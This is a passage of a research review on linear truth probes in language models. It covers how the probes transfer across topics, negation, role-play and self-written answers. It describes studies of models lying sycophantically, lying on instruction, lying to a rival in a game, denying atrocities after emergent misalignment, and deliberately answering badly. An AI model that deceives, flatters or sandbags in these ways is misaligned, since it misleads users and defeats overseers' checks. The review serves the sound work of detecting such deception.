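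The best-supported conclusion is that models encode signs of credibility, such as a familiar publication's name, a claim of authority and the style of careful analysis. These signs can be useful, since careful analysts usually describe their data. But they are easy to imitate, and there is no comparable evidence that models internally represent how often a source has been right. Guan's log of two villagers' forecasts would be a good starting point for testing whether they do. Researchers could train a probe to identify the better forecaster in some logs, then test it on logs with new names and subjects, with both forecasters writing in the same style.

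## Truth probes tested on new topics and new kinds of truth

Researchers have studied probes for the truth of a statement far more than probes for the quality of its source. A truth probe would be most useful on subjects where nobody has labelled statements as true or false, so it has to work outside its training data. Researchers disagree about how well truth probes do this, and much of the early disagreement was about sentences containing the word "not".

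### Early probes and the negation failure

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to find a truth direction without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work that followed. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on a model's activations for statements about several subjects, and the network could recognise true statements about another subject. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that a linear probe was enough and could transfer from one set of statements to another.

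A probe might transfer only because the two sets of statements use similar wording. Garg (2026) tested this in *How High Is 0.6?* by training classifiers on the statements' words and letter sequences, without activations, and comparing their accuracies with those published by Marks and Tegmark.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, Llama 2 13B | Probe, Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
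| Number comparisons | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities without "not" | Cities with "not" | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first two rows are good evidence of transfer because the wording doesn't help the classifier. In the last row, the wording is misleading. For example, "Sixty is larger than fifty" is true and "Sixty is smaller than fifty" is false. A classifier that has learned which pairs of numbers make a sentence true therefore gets every answer wrong when the comparison is reversed.

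In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's probes and drew attention to their failure on negated sentences. Azizian and colleagues reported a loss of accuracy of roughly 20% on negated statements.

A probe trained only on sentences without "not", such as "Paris is in France", might learn whether the city and the country belong together, which in those sentences is the same as being true. It would then also rate "Paris is not in France" as true, because Paris and France still belong together.

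In a toy model, each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the city is in the country and −2 if it isn't. A probe whose direction is the difference between the average true and average false activations, calculated only from sentences without "not", has weights in the ratio 1:2.

| Sentence | Truth | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
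| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | false | (−1, −2) | −1 − 4 = −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia | true | (1, −2) | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | −1 + 4 = 3 |

The probe has an AUROC of 1 on the first two sentences and 0 on the last two. If it is trained on all four sentences instead, the average true activation is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0), so the probe gives no weight to the second number and classifies every sentence correctly.

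*Truth Is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposed that real models have a similar two-dimensional structure. One direction separates true from false in all sentences, and the other also separates them but points the opposite way when the sentence contains "not". A probe that accounts for both directions can work on sentences with or without "not".

### Layers, model size and negation

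In the toy model, the probe fails because the second number is larger than the first. If their sizes were swapped, a probe trained only on sentences without "not" would give the last two sentences scores of 3 and −3 and would transfer perfectly.

Something like this swap happens between the layers of a real model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new sentences of the same form but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same kind of sentences did well on both.

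The researchers also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each direction explained. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" explained about 38% and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the other. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth.

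*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes the failure on negated statements to the model instead. The researchers trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements on the same topics. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four each in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the post-trained version of that model. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

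The trend is suggestive, but the test counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and uses only one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B this was around layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so some of its failures may be due more to the choice of layer than to the model. Larger models also don't always do better, since Marks and Tegmark's probe did much worse on negated cities in the 70B model than in the 13B one.

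Two other results in the same paper support the existence of a truth direction in Llama 3.1 8B. On statements about animals, probes scored 1.0 with the trained model but between 0.50 and 0.58 when the researchers replaced its weights with random ones. The direction therefore comes from training, not from the probes. Probes trained on simple statements also ranked answers to the MMLU exam questions better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

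This transfer has modest practical value so far. The model answered a set of trivia questions correctly 55% of the time. A probe trained on simple statements accepted 80% of the model's answers, and 64% of those were correct. These figures imply that the probe accepted about 93% of the correct answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones.

### The dispute over separate directions

Azizian and colleagues used probes to predict whether a model's answer to a question was correct. They trained a separate probe on each of seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Probes transferred well among three sets of general knowledge questions, but for most other pairs of datasets, a probe trained on one did much worse on the other than a probe trained on that task.

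Azizian and colleagues then compared the probes' directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most cosines were below 0.5. When they forced the probes to use as few of the 3,584 numbers in each activation as possible, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different numbers. They conclude that the model has several "geometries of truth" that can't be reconciled.

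Training on more tasks didn't help much. Probes trained on six datasets still did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly. Even the best weighted combination of the other six probes' directions did not reproduce the seventh probe's direction. A system of 16 small networks, with another network choosing between them, did no better than a linear probe.

The failed transfers are stronger evidence than the cosines. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is not close to perpendicular. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so two probes with a cosine of 0.4 would be far more aligned than expected by chance.

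Azizian and colleagues also differ from Marks and Tegmark in probing whether the model's own answer is correct, rather than whether a given statement is true. A probe on a given statement can use what the model knows about it. The model's answer to a word problem can be wrong because of a calculation error, which a probe could predict from signs of difficulty or uncertainty. These signs could easily differ between mathematics and trivia even if the model represents the truth of statements the same way in both.

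In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report even smaller cosines, below 0.15, between directions for school science questions, biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA. They tested two models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. The science direction did not transfer to TruthfulQA, but it did transfer to related MMLU subjects, where using it to choose answers was 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than using the models' ordinary scoring. A small cosine therefore doesn't seem to rule out transfer.

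### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues propose that both sides are partly right. Under their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain may combine several of these directions, so a general direction could exist even if the probe fails in other domains.

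They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, using statements of five kinds.

| Kind of truth | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | If *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* equals *c* | If *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* never equals *c* |
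| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

The false statements include direct negations, changed numbers and substituted names, so a probe can't succeed just by noticing the word "not".

The researchers added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they first recorded the model's answer to a science or mathematics question. They then asked again, adding a short biography in which the user claims expertise and gives an answer. If the model first chose A, the user might say D, and the model counts as lying if it switches to D. In the matching honest case, the same user says A and the model keeps A. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement.

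The second kind is expectation-inverted lying, in which the model is told to pretend to be dishonest. In the paper's introduction, Ying and colleagues count a true statement made under this instruction as a lie because it goes against what the user asked for.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the domain it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. But the probes trained on truth scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. A probe trained on sycophantic lying scored 0.60 on definitional statements, and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which means it tended to rank false statements above true ones. A single probe trained on all the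 domains did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

Sycophantic lying may be hard to detect partly because some of the apparent lies are honest changes of mind. A confident answer from a professor of physics is evidence, and a model that was unsure could reasonably adopt it. Llama switched to the user's answer on only 8.5% of questions, and more often when it had been less confident. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only cases where the model had started with a confident answer or a correct one. This makes it less likely that honest updating is the whole explanation, but doesn't rule it out.

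The results on expectation-inverted lying could arise because the probes partly track whether a statement is expected. The prompt for most of the ordinary statements is "Please tell me a fact", so the true statement is also the expected one, and the training data doesn't separate truth from expectation.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a game in which a model has to report a secret 0 or 1 truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. With allies, the true answer and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 with rivals at the last layer of Gemma 2 9B, so the activations still contained the true answer when the model lied. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on the same activations, which on its own could suggest that the model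 hides the truth when it lies.

Jayabahu's second probe was trained on about twice as much data, including labelled conversations with rivals. The secret number also appears in the prompt, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it. The experiment still shows that a very low score on deceptive text is weak evidence that a model has stopped representing the truth.

### A better measure of similarity between probes

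Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is a poor way to compare probes because it treats every dimension equally. Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation in the data is in fewer than 100 of them. Two probes can differ greatly in the other dimensions with no effect on their scores.

They instead use the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each dimension by how much the test data varies along it:

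cos<sub>Σ</sub>(**w**<sub>A</sub>, **w**<sub>B</sub>) = **w**<sub>A</sub>ᵀ Σ **w**<sub>B</sub> / (√(**w**<sub>A</sub>ᵀ Σ **w**<sub>A</sub>) × √(**w**<sub>B</sub>ᵀ Σ **w**<sub>B</sub>))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, a table of how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The vectors **w**<sub>A</sub> and **w**<sub>B</sub> are the directions of the probes from the training and test domains, respectively.

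Suppose two probes in a two-dimensional space are **w**<sub>A</sub> = (1, 3) and **w**<sub>B</sub> = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they point in roughly opposite directions. The test data contains four statements.

| Truth | Activation | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | (10, 1) | 13 | 7 |
| true | (10, −1) | 7 | 13 |
| false | (−10, 1) | −7 | −13 |
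| false | (−10, −1) | −13 | −7 |

The variance is 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, and the dimensions are uncorrelated. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore

(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 × (−3)) / (100 × 1² + 1 × 3²) = 91/109 ≈ 0.83

This describes the probes' behaviour much better, since both classify all four statements correctly. The first dimension largely determines the scores, and the probes agree on it.

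Across pairs of real datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (*R*² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In Azizian and colleagues' data, the ordinary cosine explained only 35%. A small ordinary cosine is therefore poor evidence that a model has separate notions of truth, but the failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues measured directly still need an explanation.

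The 98% is less surprising than it looks because the Mahalanobis cosine is mathematically the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained on the test domain is almost perfect there, so another probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will also do well. Calculating the measure requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the test domain, so it can explain why a probe transferred but can't predict whether one will work in a domain without labels.

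### Erasing directions one at a time

To look for general and specific directions separately, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on examples from an insider trading scenario. The next four directions, all perpendicular to one another, also did well in every domain.

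They then deleted these directions, and others shared by groups of domains, and trained new probes on single domains. The new probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in most others. Ying and colleagues say this shows that general and specific directions coexist.

In another experiment, they erased all the information that a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth, such as definitional truth, and retrained probes on the other domains. These probes remained almost perfect in their own domains. They still transferred to some other domains but failed completely on the rest, and which transfers failed depended on which kind of truth the researchers had erased. This pattern is consistent with directions that are shared by several domains but not all of them. In a mathematical model of these results, directions shared by three to six domains were the most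 important.

The specific directions may have less to do with truth than the general ones. An AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced subtle biases. If the false fictional statements share a pattern of wording that the false logical statements lack, a probe could use it, and the resulting direction would work in only one domain. A classifier given only the wording, like Garg's, would help rule this out.

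### Post-training and steering

Ying and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the post-trained versions, this fell to 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B. They suggest that post-training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood in the model's activations, which might help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models.

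The effect is less consistent in the Qwen models, where it appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. The result is also only a correlation, so showing that the change in the activations makes assistants more sycophantic would require reversing that change and checking whether the model becomes less sycophantic.

In the steering experiment, the researchers changed the activations by adding a multiple of each direction at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They then compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,024 factual questions. Most of the specific directions helped slightly. On average, they raised the logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the incorrect answer's by 0.05, which multiplies the ratio by about 1.05. The general direction lowered the logarithm by 0.07, multiplying the ratio by about 0.93.

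The helpful directions mainly made the incorrect answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the incorrect one. None of the directions had much effect when the model initially preferred the incorrect answer, so even the helpful ones mostly strengthened answers that were already right.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did badly because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and the questions tested only facts. The sycophancy direction did even more harm. A general direction could therefore help to detect falsehoods even if the model does not causally use it.

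### Statements that take more steps to check

Ying and colleagues varied the kind of truth, but checking most of their statements takes little more than recalling a fact. Poulis and colleagues varied how many steps it takes to check a statement.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
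| Counting in a list of two | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| Counting in a list of five | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
| Two counts in a list of six | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston |
| Arithmetic with one, two or three operations | 37 + 15 = 52; (37 + 15) − 4 = 48; (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

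In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes for the first four tasks were almost perfect from the early or middle layers. For the longer lists and for arithmetic, the signal appeared later and was usually weaker. A probe trained on five-city lists had an AUROC of about 0.82 on new five-city lists, while a probe trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on them. Performance already fell at three cities. With two cities, the model can check each one and doesn't need to count.

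Arithmetic followed the same pattern. Probes trained on problems with one operation did much worse on problems with two and worse still on problems with three, and probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. But probes trained on one operation transferred very well to simple facts about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25. Calculations and geography have little in common, so this transfer is better evidence of a shared signal than transfer between two sets of facts would be.

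The failures on harder tasks are more difficult to interpret because Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could answer these questions. The model may not have finished the calculation by the last token of the statement, in which case there would be no representation of the statement's truth for the probe to detect. The harder statements are also longer, which could affect the probes in other ways.

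The truth directions also depend on the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original ones. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations, which had transferred weakly to simple facts, now scored 0.96 on those facts. Leaving out "Answer" brought the directions close to the original ones again, so the question alone did not cause the change. These comparisons use the ordinary cosine, which can exaggerate the difference, but some of the probes also lost accuracy when applied to the new prompt.

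### One notion of truth or a list of domains

A probe trained on several domains could classify statements in all of them correctly without finding anything the domains share. Suppose three domains each have their own truth dimension. True statements are (1, 0, 0, 0) in the first domain, (0, 1, 0, 0) in the second and (0, 0, 1, 0) in the third, and false statements have −1 in place of the 1. A probe with weights (1, 1, 1, 0) classifies all three domains perfectly. In a fourth domain, where only the last dimension marks truth, every statement scores 0, so the probe can't separate true statements from false ones. If another dimension marked truth in every domain, a probe that used it would work on the fourth domain without any examples from it.

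Azizian and colleagues' results seem to fit a set of task-specific directions better than a single general one. Their probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes' weights, and a probe trained on six tasks didn't work well on the seventh. Ying and colleagues also raise the possibility that their general directions are combinations of specific ones. The five perpendicular general directions don't settle whether this is so, because if each domain had five directions of its own, a probe could add them across domains to produce five general ones.

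The transfer among the five kinds of truth is harder to explain this way. A probe trained only on definitions never saw a statement about chromosomes or Peter Pan, so it can't have stored a separate rule for each. These domains must share some signal, and the transfer from arithmetic to cities also supports this. But the signal may be something other than truth, such as how expected a statement is. Von Klinski and colleagues found that each of eight earlier probes failed at least one test that set truth against likelihood, obedience to instructions or the beliefs of a character the model was playing. A shared format can also produce transfer. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly identified its lies about science and history, but the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned the template all the lies followed.

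The evidence is weaker for a notion of truth that also covers the two kinds of lying. If the expectation-inverted examples follow the definition in Ying and colleagues' introduction, the joint probe has to rate "Paris is in France" as honest after an ordinary request and as a lie after an instruction to be dishonest. The sentence is literally true both times, so the probe must also be using the context. It might detect honesty in a broader sense, or it might have learned an exception for one kind of prompt.

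A fairer test would leave one kind of lying out of the training data and apply the joint probe to it. Ying and colleagues held back individual examples but don't report doing so for a whole kind of lying. They cite Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), whose probes transferred much better to new tasks after training on more than 40 datasets, but warn that even a probe trained on very varied data may miss new kinds of deception.

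## Role-play, self-written text and other checks on what truth probes measure

A truth probe may track what the model represents as true, what the current speaker would say, or some surface feature that true statements share. These usually coincide when the model discusses ordinary facts as an assistant, but they can differ when it plays Charles Darwin, because it then asserts things it would otherwise deny.

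### Probing a model that plays Darwin

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters from the past. Ten were historical figures, such as Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each character had 120 statements of each kind.

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
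|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is within the top row. A probe that tracks modern truth should give both statements low scores, whoever is speaking, while one that tracks the speaker's opinions should score the aether statement higher when the model plays Darwin.

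The researchers induced the characters by describing them in a prompt, by giving the model up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life without naming the character, or by finetuning the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. They also used a more intensive method, Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's outlook, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on narrow bad examples (here, harmful medical advice) makes a model misaligned on many other subjects.

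The researchers trained the probes on 1,600 ordinary true and false statements and rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. To test behaviour, they presented a false claim as the model's own earlier statement, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often the model stood by the claim. They also checked whether the model reasoned from the claim when answering another question. These are the results for Llama.

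| Training | Rise in falsehoods' probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character finetuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompting and ordinary finetuning both produced convincing characters. Llama gave in-character answers about its identity 100% of the time with a prompt and 98% of the time after finetuning. Finetuning brought its general outlook closer to the character's than prompting did, with ratings of 87 and 59 out of 100. But finetuning raised the score of the character's false beliefs only to 0.43, while statements that were true both in the character's time and now scored 0.86.

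When challenged about the aether, the finetuned Darwin stayed in role but withdrew the claim, saying that physics was outside his competence. Darwin's description included modesty, so the withdrawal could be accurate role-play. However, the finetuned characters defended true statements 65% of the time, so modesty doesn't fully explain why they gave up the false ones.

The role still had some effect on the probe. Prompting and finetuning lowered its scores in general, but lowered them less for the character's false beliefs than for falsehoods the character would reject. The difference at layer 56, before rescaling, was 0.86 for prompting and 0.93 for finetuning, so finetuning added little. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as a selective shift towards the character's worldview.

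A control weakens that interpretation for Llama. Biographical facts about the right character produced a difference of 0.88, but facts about other characters produced 0.67 and encyclopedia facts produced roughly 0.35, so much of the effect may come from the presence of biographical text. In Qwen, only facts about the right character had a positive effect.

These Llama control figures also come from layer 30. The researchers trained their probes on plain text, and at layers 24 to 30 the probes did no better than chance on the same kind of statements in chat format. At layer 56 the probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the chat-format statements, so the results from that layer deserve more weight. At that layer, Open Character Training raised probe scores for the character's false beliefs by 0.20 more than for falsehoods the character would reject, while ordinary finetuning produced no such gain.

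Emergent misalignment caused the largest change, but only a partial one. The 0.28 in the table is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, and the corresponding rise in Qwen was 0.15. There was little change for neutral falsehoods. The misaligned Llama defended its false claims more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%), so it had not simply become more likely to defend any claim. Character training with the same number of examples had a smaller effect.

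Some of these claims mix fact with approval, such as one that calls Pol Pot's evacuation of cities reasonable and harmless. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on factual statements also work on ethical ones, so a rising score could reflect greater approval rather than a change in how the model represents what happened.

### What role-play implies for the truthful persona

Darwin's beliefs about the aether did not score close to 1 on the truth direction. They should have if the direction encoded only what the current speaker would say, as the truthful persona hypothesis might suggest. The result fits the finding of Mallen and colleagues that a model can represent the correct answer while giving Bob's wrong one.

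Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary finetuning selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment changes the model's worldview. If so, the truth signal might track what the default assistant believes, even when the assistant is playing someone else. Their experiment can't distinguish such a signal from one that tracks truth itself, because the default assistant agrees with modern consensus on nearly every statement they used.

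Other conversations changed the signal much more. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, probed Gemma 3 27B as it processed "yes" and "no" answers. After they told the model it was opposite day, a probe trained on ordinary answers soon ranked false answers above true ones. To correct this, they trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day answers.

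The new probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probe reversed on questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, but remained roughly accurate on basic science. When the researchers replayed an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the probe's output switched each time Gemma took the other side.

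That switching is strong evidence that the probe partly tracked the speaker's position. Lampinen and colleagues also attribute it to role-play rather than a change in the model's underlying knowledge. The effect was much weaker after science-fiction stories, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed little change.

The studies may disagree because Gemma was playing a version of itself, while Llama was playing a historical figure whose views differ from the assistant's. The statement's position is a less likely explanation, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statement into the assistant's turn. The dispute over whether models are conscious doesn't explain the reversal on chakras. *Not One Belief* (2026) found a related effect with short factual answers: the output of a fixed probe on Qwen2.5 7B changed with the answer the model kept during a dialogue.

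The truth signal therefore depends on the conversation, but it doesn't just track the current persona. An experimenter could test which roles change the signal by presenting the same false claims to one model while it plays Darwin, speaks as itself and narrates a story, then comparing the probe's scores.

### Answers the model wrote itself

Most truth probes learn from sentences that researchers wrote or built from templates. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues tested whether Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe also works on a model's own answers. They first reproduced the original results on two Meta models, Llama 2 7B and the older OPT-6.7B, leaving one topic out of the probe's training each time.

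Many of the original falsehoods were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", so a probe could succeed just by detecting improbable sentences. The researchers prevented this by using perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text higher probability, to choose plausible replacements. They kept a fact only if the true version ranked among the most probable 10% of the alternatives, then sampled a false version from those with perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one.

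For each model, the hardest test used TriviaQA questions that it answered correctly in about half of ten attempts. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers. The probes were trained on questions from some quiz websites and then classified answers to questions from another. The table gives average accuracy at the best layer.

| Statements | Llama 2 7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Templates with random falsehoods | 83% | 71% |
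| Templates with plausible falsehoods | 74% | 65% |
| The model's own trivia answers | 59% | 58% |

Training on plausible falsehoods raised Llama's score in the middle row to 77%. The probes therefore track more than obvious implausibility, but they were barely useful on the trivia answers. Results on two other sets of questions were similar.

The selection of questions makes this a demanding test. Each question has both right and wrong answers, so a probe can't succeed by recognising difficult questions. But the model may be guessing on these questions, in which case its activations contain no settled answer to detect. The original probe had done better on 245 other sentences written by OPT, where Servedio and colleagues reproduced its AUROC at 0.77.

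Those who rely on probes can reply that these probes were applied to the wrong token. Servedio and colleagues used the last token, but Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, detected errors better by probing the exact tokens that contain the answer. In "The battle took place in 1066, near the coast", that would mean probing "1066" instead of "coast". Even so, Orgad and colleagues found that their probes generalised only between tasks that require similar skills.

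Better placement may not help with every error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. The paper describes two kinds of hallucination. The activations for one largely overlap with those for correct answers, while the other forms separate clusters and is easier to detect. When a model confidently recalls a wrong fact, its activations may therefore look much like those for a correct one.

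Answer format can also affect how well a truth direction generalises. Armstrong and colleagues generated five answers to each TriviaQA question and used a direction learned from short science answers to choose among them. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's ordinary answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever one was available would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the difference between short exam answers and free-form text.

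### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a "neither" class to handle statements whose subject a model may never have encountered, like the one about Bissau. They tested it on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The "neither" statements contained invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

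Their method, sAwMIL, trains separate probes to distinguish true statements from the rest, false ones from the rest, and "neither" statements from the rest. It searches all the tokens of a statement for the informative ones, then converts the three scores *z* into probabilities:

*p*<sub>k</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>)

If a statement about Staakess has rescaled scores of −1 for true, 0.5 for false and 2 for neither, the probabilities are about 4%, 18% and 79%. Conformal prediction then uses held-out examples to set thresholds and returns a set of possible labels. This set contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, if new statements resemble the held-out ones.

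Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also let older two-class probes abstain by counting a statement as "neither" when conformal prediction did not return exactly one label. These probes still often confidently labelled invented statements true or false. sAwMIL did better and transferred better between subjects. An ordinary three-class probe did about as well as sAwMIL on the last token, so much of the improvement there came from the extra class.

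They also tested whether moving activations along each direction changed the probability of the correct word more than the probability of a random word. The standardised effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL, 0.41 for Bürger and colleagues' two-direction probe, and 0.16 for a simple difference between averages. The two-direction probe had nearly as much causal influence as sAwMIL, although it transferred less well.

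The comparison is arguably uneven, because only the three-class probes saw examples of "neither" in training. A two-class probe might still rank statements correctly once another method has removed the ones the model can't judge. The three-class probes may also use "neither" to mark strange names instead of missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that they need more natural examples, such as statements about events after a model's training data ends.

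Their conclusion that true and false are not opposites is also less secure than it looks. Suppose true and false statements are exact opposites, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and "neither" statements lie at (0, 1). The direction from the average of the other two classes to "true" is (1.5, −0.5), and the corresponding direction for "false" is (−1.5, −0.5). The cosine between these directions is −0.8, not −1, because each probe also has to exclude the "neither" statements.

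### What the outputs already reveal

An accurate probe adds little if the model's answer probabilities already contain the same information. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much activations add by predicting errors from output signals alone, then including activations and recording the improvement in AUROC.

| Task | Gain in Qwen | Gain in Llama |
|---|---|---|
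| Questions about whether identifiers exist in a database | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.029 | 0.060 |

All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, but only Llama's gain on multiple-choice questions was clearly above 0.02. The gains on identifiers were small partly because the baseline left little room for improvement. In Qwen, the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98, so a probe could score very well there without adding any information beyond the identifier.

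*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with simple features of the prompt, including the question's difficulty category. Activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise, and did 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. They were more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. This makes sense because the model itself produces a refusal, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

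In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues used a model's own representation of a question, and separately other models' representations of it, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Both worked about equally well on standard tests. The researchers suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right. This supports the explanation that Joshi and colleagues' question-only probe picks up question difficulty.

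There is substantial evidence on the other side. Armstrong and colleagues used 50 labelled questions to find a direction for choosing TruthfulQA answers. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using this direction gave the correct answer 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% when choosing the answer with the highest average token probability. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that linear models trained on activations from a few dozen examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language models' written answers did. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

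In these comparisons, the probe is trained on labelled examples, but the model's ordinary output is produced without them. On TruthfulQA, a direction learned from science questions improved accuracy by only 5 to 13 points in the three smallest models, so most of the large gain depended on examples from TruthfulQA itself. The probe may have learned how correct answers in TruthfulQA are worded. A classifier trained on the wording of the same 50 questions would show how much of the gain this explains.

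The case for using activations is strongest when a model conceals what it knows, because its outputs are then least informative. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) fitted a direction on honest answers to multiple-choice questions, then applied it when the model deliberately answered badly. The direction identified the correct option with a score of 0.89, against a baseline of 0.36 for items the model didn't know. Activations could therefore help a lot with deliberate mistakes even if they help little with honest ones.

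### Controls for future probe studies

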